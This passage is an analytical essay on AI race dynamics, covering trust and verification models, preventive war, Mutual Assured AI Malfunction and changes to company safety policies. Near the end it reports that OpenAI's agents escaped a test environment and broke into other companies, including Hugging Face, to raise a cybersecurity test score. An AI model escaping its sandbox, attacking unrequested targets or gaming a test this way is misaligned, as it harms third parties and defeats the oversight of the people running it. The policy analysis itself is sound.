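*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five factors that help AI companies cooperate on safety: high trust, large shared gains from cooperation, small losses from cooperating when the other side does not, little advantage from cheating, and large shared losses if everybody cheats. Trust changes the estimate p, and the other four factors correspond to the four scores in the table. Changing one score at a time shows how each moves the threshold.

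| Factor | Change to the scores | A side races if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | None | 33% |
| Shared upside | Joint restraint rises from 4 to 6 | 60% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone rises from 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone falls from 3 to 2 | 50% |
| Shared downside | A joint race falls from 2 to 1 | 50% |

Two rivals who cannot learn to trust each other may still cooperate if they limit how much a broken promise would hurt the side that kept it. For example, a company that slows down for three months at a time risks less than one that stops for two years.

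Some of the suspicion may also rest on a mistaken belief about how much a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues note that the first company into a market often does worse than those that follow, because latecomers can learn from its research and mistakes. Among other measures, they propose correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development. They also warn that treating companies as driven only by profit can be self-fulfilling. A company that constantly hears that its rivals will never slow down raises its estimate of p in the table.

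### Whether a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence has the structure of the first game, with a score of 3 or less for racing alone. It starts from what supporters of a race already believe, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. It then works out what a government with these beliefs should expect if it raced.

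A state that values survival should prefer a world in which nobody races to one in which it races alone, because racing alone carries three dangers. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the project to avoid ending up at the winner's mercy. If the project survived, its developers might lose control of the system. An advantage over every other army and every other AI system would probably require capabilities to improve extremely fast, which is when methods of control are most likely to fail. If the developers did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so a democracy that won the race might cease to be a democracy.

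In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should race only if it is more than 89 per cent sure that its rival will. The paper concludes that cooperation could be possible even with far from perfect verification, meaning technical and institutional ways of checking that a rival keeps to an agreement.

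This optimism depends on the last two numbers, which make being left behind only slightly worse than a joint race because both are assumed to be dreadful. A government that fears subjection more than it fears an accident would consider being left behind much worse. If holding back alone is worth −8, the threshold drops from 89 to 47 per cent.

In another example from the same paper, the level of suspicion needed to start building is lower still. The United States in this example is close to building superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with survival would build whenever the suspected chance of a Chinese project exceeded the risk it saw in its own, as it does here. The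 example leaves out war and the threat to democracy, and including them would raise the threshold. Even so, a government that trusts its engineers to keep control may need very little suspicion to start.

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a state believes it can avoid all three dangers. Suppose a safe victory is worth 20, a failed attempt 0 and joint restraint 10. A state that gives itself more than an even chance of a safe victory should then race even if it is sure that its rival will not. A state that wants to dominate others, not merely survive, would value victory more and need less confidence. Only one of the two governments needs to think like this, because the other then has to expect a race. *The Manhattan Trap* shows that people who call superintelligence decisive should also take its dangers seriously, but governments may still judge those dangers differently. Rendall and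 colleagues expect that even those who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

It seems natural that rivals who know more about each other would panic less. Armstrong and colleagues found that they may take more risks. Their teams choose a level of safety in one of three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everybody's. With two teams, the highest enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

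- nobody's capability known: 0 per cent
- own capability known: 33 per cent
- everybody's capability known: 42 per cent

A team that knows nothing about either side's capability has an even chance of being ahead already, in which case cutting safety adds danger for no benefit. A team that knows only its own capability has a reason to take that risk if it is weak. When everything is public, two strong teams that discover they are level cut their precautions, although each would have felt safe without knowing the other's capability. Public information can become safer than private information when teams are less hostile. With enmity and maximum capability both at 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent with no information, 78 per cent with private information and 67 per cent with public information.

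Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model by letting luck affect who wins. Knowing the gap then has two opposite effects. States that are far apart feel less pressure to cut safety, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear, while states that are close together cut safety more. The second effect is larger only when a small lead nearly decides the race. In one numerical case, states that know each other's capabilities become less safe than states that know only their own once a lead worth a tenth of the full safety range gives the leader about a 65 per cent chance of winning. If luck matters more than that, sharing the information reduces the risk. As in the original model, states are at least as safe knowing nothing as knowing only their own capability.

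Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, after the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and the Americans rushed to launch their own satellite within four months. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. When the gap between rivals seems large, however, secrecy can start or speed up a race, as in the "missile gap", when American officials greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. They picked these cases to illustrate the model, and the cases differ in many other ways, so they are weak evidence for it.

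Both models also have rivals choose their level of safety only once, so a team that learns it is tied with its rival can respond only by taking more risk. AI companies can adjust their speed from month to month, so each can also use information about the other to make its restraint depend on the other's.

This is why Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In one version of their model, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, a fixed time after developing it. Each firm paces until it discovers that its rival has raced, and then races for good. A firm that cheats can use the delay to build a lead that its rival will never close. If the danger is moderate, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short.

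The formulas give an estimate of how short that delay must be. In the earlier example, profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 5 per cent if both pace. Suppose also that a year of a firm's own progress adds 30 per cent to its profits, a year of its rival's progress takes away 20 per cent, and the firm discounts future profits at 15 per cent a year. If racing ahead of safety research carries a 6 per cent annual chance of disaster, pacing breaks down once firms can hide their progress for more than about a year. If the chance is 8 per cent, pacing can survive a delay of about three years. Above 15 per cent, it can survive any delay, because cheating is too dangerous for the firm that does it.

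The model probably understates the problem because it treats a hidden system as harmless and unprofitable until its developer deploys it. Companies already run unreleased AI agents internally, and a hidden system could do damage, or speed up research on the next system, before anyone outside knew it existed. Rendall and colleagues expect racing itself to promote secrecy, so a race would also remove the information that firms need to slow down.

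### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. Such statements don't commit either man to pausing, but they are what one would expect from people in a trust dilemma.

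In this model, two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good, and development is dangerous until both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they eventually stop, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to go on. If the rival takes time to find out, the firm that stopped is stuck with an ageing product while the rival keeps advancing and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, two firms that both want to stop may keep racing until there is a disaster.

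In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a race is harder to stop when each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. If the firms have little trust in each other, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. With high trust, two rational firms will very probably stop.

Detecting a rival's stop faster does not always help. If the model's unit of time is a year, racing in one numerical example leads to disaster after a year on average, and each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than 28 months on average to arrive, the two firms can still keep to an agreed stopping date, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, each prefers to carry on until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither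 stops. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. An inspection system that speeds up detection, but not by enough, could therefore break up an agreement that would have held without it.

These firms need very little trust because racing is almost suicidal in this example, so even a small chance that a rival will cooperate is worth taking. If that chance is below about 5 per cent, no speed of detection is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Less dangerous technology would require more trust, which is more worrying if companies disagree about how dangerous their systems are.

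### What verification would have to check

The more suspicious the parties are to begin with, the better verification must be. In the first game, a side races if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing exceeds one third. Suppose A initially puts that chance at 50 per cent, and inspectors never accuse an innocent state. If the inspectors catch more than half of all violations, a clean report brings A's estimate below one third, and A can hold back. If A starts at 80 per cent, they have to catch more than seven violations in eight. Trust and inspection can partly replace each other, but bitter rivals would need an agreement that is much easier to check.

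Verification can help even if racing alone scores 5, provided the other side has time to respond. Suppose a side that cheats scores at a rate of 5 until its rival finds out and joins the race, and at a rate of 2 from then on. It will score less than the 4 it would get by keeping the agreement if the rival discovers the cheating before two thirds of the contest is over. Verification doesn't offer this protection if the cheating side can gain an irreversible advantage before its rival reacts.

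Inspectors would have to follow four things, and they get harder to see further down the list.

| What to check | Main methods | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, counts of declared stock | Smuggling, old stock, computing power rented abroad |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | A building looks the same whatever its chips are computing |
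| Training runs | Records made by the chips, outside auditors | Tampering, or work divided among many small sites |
| Algorithmic progress | Whistleblowers, evaluators inside companies | A new idea leaves no physical trace |

*The Manhattan Trap* suggests that rivals could detect the physical parts of a superintelligence project. The project would need enormous data centres, which satellites and other intelligence methods could find without the owner country's help. The paper also proposes using whistleblowers, auditors and hardware controls on the chips, so that anyone cheating would have to get past all of these checks.

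Satellites and whistleblowers are already available, but methods for checking what a chip has been doing are less mature. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the network they are training. Inspectors could then rerun short stretches of the declared training and check whether they get the same result. This works only on chips that inspectors know about and that nobody has tampered with. The 2026 open letter on pacing called for work on such tools, which suggests that no complete set existed yet.

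A more basic difficulty is that checking compliance with an agreement can expose the secrets of the side being inspected. *The Manhattan Trap* takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that it explains why arms control is so rare. Inspections must reveal enough to create trust without revealing so much that they help an enemy plan an attack. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements are most likely to work when military uses of a technology are easy to distinguish from civilian ones and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces.

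General-purpose AI fails both tests, and the paper acknowledges that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail too. It predicts that superintelligence will be different because it would be built in a separate and unusually large project. States could also keep that project's data centres away from computers that serve the military, so that inspectors would see less of the military's work. That separation is doubtful if superintelligence comes from the same companies that sell AI to everyone else. The next commercial model and the forbidden project might then use the same chips and staff, and differ mainly in how capable the resulting system was.

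Algorithmic progress would also weaken the physical checks. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given system every year, after three years a data centre one eighth of the original size could produce it. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the size at which they inspect a site, and would soon be visiting ordinary businesses. The paper concedes that such progress would make control harder, as would methods for training one system across many distant sites.

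Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators in companies to track internal research and report on it before deployment. They name METR, an AI evaluation group that published a pilot assessment of companies' internal agents in May 2026. Such evaluators could shorten the delay that makes cheating attractive. However, they need the company's consent, and two hostile governments would have to find evaluators they both trusted. To confirm that a laboratory has found no shortcut, an evaluator must know what its researchers have found, which is the information the laboratory least wants a rival to have.

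## How a race could lead to war

War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so two governments that know roughly how a war would end should prefer to divide whatever is at stake without fighting. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions, and gave two main reasons why rational states might fight anyway. One is private information, because each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does and has a reason to exaggerate both. The other is a commitment problem, in which a settlement would suit both sides but one cannot trust the other to honour it later.

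### When waiting is worse than fighting

Suppose two states contest something worth 100, and one of them is about to become much stronger. The other state expects to keep only 10 if it waits. If it fights now, it has an even chance of winning everything but would lose 20 to war damage whether it wins or not, so fighting is worth 50 − 20, or 30. It therefore attacks, even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone. This is a preventive attack, made to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

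A deal could leave both states better off than a war. If war also does 20 of damage to the rising state, it too expects 30 from fighting, so it would gain by promising the declining state 35 and keeping 65. But once the rising state is strong, it can take back 25 of the 35, and the declining state knows this. The promise prevents war only if something binds the rising state to keep it. A more destructive war would also remove the declining state's incentive to fight. If the damage to it were 60, it would expect −10 from fighting and would wait.

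The rising state could try to compensate the declining state in advance. If it can transfer only 15 before its power grows, the declining state ends up with 25, which is still less than 30. A slower shift in power would leave time to transfer more. Robert Powell (2006) argued that the same mechanism underlies preventive wars and several other kinds of conflict, and that large, rapid shifts in power make it dangerous. Many people expect AI to cause such a shift, particularly if there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build better AI systems.

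Real governments are less certain about the future than the state in this example. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that an adversary of the United States may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the Americans are on course to get one, or that they would use it to destroy other states. Suppose that, if it waits, the declining state keeps 10 if all three are true and 50 otherwise. It should then attack only if it thinks the chance of all three is above one half. If it thinks each is independent and 70 per cent likely, the combined chance is 34 per cent, so it should wait, which is worth about 36. But if it values subjection at −50 instead of 10, it should attack at any chance above 20 per cent.

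### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to a credible American promise. First, the penalty for breaking it has to outweigh what a far more powerful United States could gain by doing so. In the example, breaking the promise is worth 25, so a loss of reputation worth 5 would not prevent it. A sum of money that seems a large guarantee today might also look trivial after rapid economic growth. Second, a president may intend restraint, but a successor may not, and overwhelming power may change the intentions of whoever holds it.

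Public promises usually work because leaders expect to be punished for breaking them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. The fact that private companies build the most advanced systems may do little to reassure rival states. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

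One option Patell and Guest consider is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. They think reassurance would be very difficult if everyone were sure the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty. An adversary that expects to catch up also needs US restraint to last only until it does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that preventive war becomes particularly plausible when rivals cannot or will not bind themselves.

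### How AI could bring states to that point

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might be able to destroy a rival's critical infrastructure in one cyberattack, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, leaving even a nuclear-armed rival at its mercy. The rival government might not know which of the two the state was about to achieve, and could assume it was a strategic monopoly.

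To gain such a monopoly, a state would need AI that could find submarines at sea and missile launchers on land, or a defence that no missile could get through. Doubts about whether nuclear forces would survive an attack are dangerous even without a monopoly. A government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to launch them early in a crisis, like Schelling's householder facing the burglar. Rendall and colleagues note that this could happen even if the fear were unjustified.

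Automation could leave less time to correct such a mistake. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, describes a "flash war" in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by the American research organisation RAND. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. One side's system might classify a radar fault as an attack and ready its missiles, and the other side's system might respond before anyone had checked the radar. Such a war would result from bad information and haste rather than a commitment problem. Competition adds to the danger because a state that has people make each decision reacts more slowly than one that does not.

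In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would follow such a rule. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly automated retaliation, and a weaker state that is losing ground might want something similar. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, writes in the same collection that there is reason for optimism because the historical evidence strongly suggests wars do not start by accident. Brundage answers that leaders in past crises always had at least some time to talk, which faster systems might take away.

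An AI race could aggravate the dispute over Taiwan, which might cause a war even without one. China claims the island, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. If American companies pull ahead using chips that Chinese companies cannot buy, Beijing may conclude that waiting would weaken its position. It would also lose less than Washington if fighting stopped the factories. Fearon adds, in his essay for the RAND collection, that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Both governments care about the island's political status for reasons other than chips, so competition over AI would only partly explain such a war.

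Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: defeat, war and loss of control. A state that speeds up to avoid defeat makes the other two more likely. They also expect governments to misjudge who would win a war. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often inaccurate, so both sides may enter a crisis confident of victory. One side may be confident only because it doesn't know that hackers have already broken into its weapons systems.

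Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially far worse than defeat or war. But a race can carry several independent risks, and *Against racing to AGI* stresses that these add up. If a race brought a 10 per cent chance of war and an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control, the chance of at least one would be 19 per cent. Showing that war is unlikely would therefore not be enough to show that racing is safe.

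### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of preventive action could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states avoid attacking each other because retaliation would destroy them. Their argument has five steps.

1. A state that rushes to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it loses control of the system or keeps it.
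2. Rivals that want to survive therefore have a reason to stop the project.
3. They have the means to do so. Spies or hackers could spoil the training of a model, and missiles could destroy a data centre.
4. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from trying.
5. Each state therefore gives up the attempt to dominate the others, though it can still use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces.

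Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the leading AI powers are already in a state of MAIM. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities and give rivals some view of what happens inside. If MAIM worked, it would avoid the commitment problem, because a state that cannot gain overwhelming power does not have to promise restraint in using it.

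The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the timing differs. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival has finished, based on intelligence about what the rival is building. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that such intelligence would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Suppose 10 of 100 suspicious projects are real attempts at superintelligence, and spies correctly identify 8 of them but also wrongly flag 18 of the other 90. If every flagged project were attacked, more than two thirds of the attacks would hit the wrong target.

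The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is more optimistic about China's ability to detect American progress, because it expects American security to be too weak to stop China from following technical work inside American projects. But the threat of sabotage also gives each side a reason to improve its security and scatter its work among smaller sites, so a more effective threat may make later projects harder to find.

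Governments would also need to agree on what justifies an attack. A missile launch is a clear event, but superintelligence might emerge from a long series of ordinary improvements. A state that attacks early may start a conflict over a commercial product, but if it waits, its rival may already be able to defend itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list defining thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which have no clear test of success and need continual adjustment.

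*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might leave most of the other country's AI project intact and give that country a reason to retaliate.

A state loses less by attempting sabotage than by going to war, so it may try sabotage even when it will probably fail. In the example, the declining state keeps 10 if its rival grows strong and 50 if the rival does not. A cyberattack with a 5 per cent chance of stopping the rival's growth gains the state 2 on average, so the state should attempt it if it loses only 1 by doing so. Mueller argues more generally that a state with little to lose by attacking is tempted to do so even at very poor odds. He adds that it may be unclear who carried out a covert attack, which makes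 it harder to deter attackers with threats of retaliation. MAIM could therefore bring frequent small attacks, each with some risk of escalation, without stopping the race.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, because attacks would be less likely to succeed. The strategy would also weaken MAIM, which requires AI projects to stay vulnerable.

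### Why preventive war may be unlikely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios for RAND and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. A revised version, which the newsletter Import AI quotes, lists four factors that affect the risk: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, the losses it would bring, and whether leaders consider conflict with the rival inevitable. It finds the risk highest when leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the first state to develop the technology would keep its lead.

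Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent one. A state that already has the technology knows that it works and may be able to use it in the attack, although a state without it has more to fear. Suppose a state with a monopoly holds 90 of 100 units in dispute and expects to fall to 50 once its rival catches up. If AI gives it an 80 per cent chance of winning all 100 in a war that would do it 20 units of damage, fighting is worth 60, which is more than the 50 it would otherwise keep. If the damage were 60, fighting would be worth only 20 and the state should accept the loss of its monopoly.

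Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect a war to be at least that harmful, and Fearon argues in his RAND essay that AI will not change this. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the United States' population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. An attacker using AI would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets, to remove that protection.

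Both are extremely demanding. If a state has 200 well-protected weapons and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one independently, the chance that at least one survives is about 87 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent, it is about 18 per cent. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation beforehand. The defender can also add decoys, move submarines into inland lakes or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country. Fearon concedes that these countermeasures could themselves be dangerous, and that he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds.

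If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI loses much less than the declining state in the example, and attacking would harm it far more. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also argues that preventive war is unlikely, because AI would not bring decisive victories, but only to the extent that policymakers believe this. Leaders act on what they believe about AI, as Mueller stresses, and they may be wrong. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to get Soviet missiles removed, and Rendall and colleagues argue that a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

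Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, considers the uncertain period before artificial general intelligence arrives more dangerous than the arrival itself, and suggests that fast, visible progress could be safer than slow progress. Such progress would help prevent wars caused by misjudgement. But Powell's mechanism counts against speed, because a faster shift in power leaves less time for the weaker side to get concessions or for anyone to build trust.

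These doubts weaken the claim that competition is the larger source of catastrophic risk. A cyberattack on a data centre would probably kill few people, so preventive action would cause deaths on the scale of a million only if it escalated. Fearon's own view is closer to the opposite of the claim, since he worries more about AI giving individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction than about war between great powers. However, he says he has no considered view on AI systems acting on their own, so his argument does not cover the danger that Rendall and colleagues consider the worst.

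Many leaders also doubt that superintelligence is coming. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction while they have no experience of it. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Such doubts lower the risk of war, but they give governments less reason to insist on careful development and may lead them to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

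The protection might also disappear suddenly. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival's best systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Sceptical governments would then have to take superintelligence seriously just as power was shifting fastest, with little time to negotiate a credible promise.

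## What competition has done to safety practice at AI companies

A race could also kill millions without a war if it makes companies careless about the dangerous systems they build. The formal models predict that companies under pressure will take less care, but most of the numbers in those models are invented. The companies' promises, tests and accidents since 2023 are another way to check this prediction.

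### What would count as evidence

Suppose a company cuts its safety tests from eight weeks to three just after a rival releases a better model. Competition may be the reason, but it may also be that software now does in days what used to take people weeks, or that the company's own new model differs little from one it has already tested. The evidence that competition caused the cut would be strong if the tests had not become more efficient and a similar company without rivals had kept testing for eight weeks.

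Every frontier developer has had rivals for years, so nobody can compare one that faces competition with one that does not. The evidence therefore consists of insiders' accounts, written policies, the reasons companies give for their decisions, and experiments with volunteers. The companies' reasons need some caution, because executives who simply want more revenue look better if they can say that careless rivals left them no choice.

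### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangers. Testers had six months to check GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and one of them said they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. People familiar with the tests told the newspaper that the time had been cut because of pressure to keep up with competitors.

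The Decoder noted that OpenAI published a new version of its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, shortly after these reports. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a growing set of automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence" of model improvements, alongside slower reviews by experts. With automation, a week of testing might well reveal more than a month used to. But OpenAI was fitting its tests to the speed of development, and automated tests mostly find the problems their designers thought to look for, so they could miss the kind of capability that took people two months to discover in GPT-4.

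Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, although it had promised to publish such reports with major releases. Google called the March release experimental. A late report is weaker evidence of poor safety practice than short tests are, because a company can finish its tests on time and be slow to write them up. The delay mainly shows that outsiders had no chance to object before people started using the model.

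### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

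OpenAI has therefore promised that if it relaxes its safeguards in response to a careless rival, it will not go as far as the rival has. The third condition is less protective than it sounds, because a rival's release may already have made the world so dangerous that one more risky system seems to add little. In a hypothetical case where the rival's system brings a 2 per cent chance of disaster and each company that then relaxes its safeguards adds 0.3 percentage points, four such companies would raise the total to 3.2 per cent, even though each could honestly call its own contribution small.

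The clause drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025), but it was still part of the framework OpenAI was using in September 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the framework to the company's Astra model and found that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may be removed.

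A clause like this is good evidence that a company expects competition to affect its safety standards, but only the company's use of the clause would show that competition had lowered them.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy included a promise to stop developing and releasing more capable models if the company could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. The company removed that promise on 24 February 2026.

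Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, because models passed the quick tests and better models appeared before slower studies finished. Governments had become less interested in regulation. Some of the strongest safeguards also seemed out of reach for any single company. For example, the RAND researchers who defined the highest level of security against model theft had called it "currently not possible".

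Competition did not cause the problems with tests or security, but a company with no competitors could wait until its tests improved or the security became possible. Anthropic believed that waiting would let someone less careful take the lead, so it treated these problems as a reason to change the policy.

The old promise to pause was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote had always allowed exceptions. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest policy is better than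 a promise the company would not keep. They also note that the prospect of a costly pause gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it replaced the general promise with three that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it has a significant lead |
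| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means roughly a model that could replace or greatly speed up a top research team. None of the three commitments covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, and it is probably also when the public would most want somebody to slow down. The first commitment closely resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice* that a leader can be more careful the further ahead it is.

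This is some of the clearest evidence for the first premise, because a company that wants a reputation for safety has said in writing that how careful it is depends on its rivals. But Anthropic gave up only safeguards it had promised for the future, and nobody knows whether it would have kept that promise.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), the signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February change. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as people who want AI to develop faster. They probably did not all sign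 for the same reason, and their number is not evidence about how Anthropic tests its models. But they identified a real weakness in Anthropic's reasoning, which is that no company will be the first to take care if each waits for proof that the others are careful.

### The call to slow down

By then the companies had spent several months discussing how to slow down together. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

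Soon afterwards more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the petition asked the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. The signatories were self-selected and may not be typical of their colleagues, but they see how their companies make decisions and had little to gain by exaggerating the pressure.

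*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. The company also began to monitor its most capable models continuously during training, which uses about 20 per cent more computing power. This is an unusually clear example of a company giving up time and computing power for safety, and OpenAI did so without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In early September, days after rating Astra as Critical, OpenAI released the model with added safeguards.

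Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In the same article, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits.

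Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Amodei gave two reasons for a change of mind. AI was now speeding up its own development, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had acted together against targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Within 6 to 12 months, Amodei feared, a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The essay proposed three steps:

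1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Evaluators can reveal how a company works, but their presence does not oblige it to go slower.

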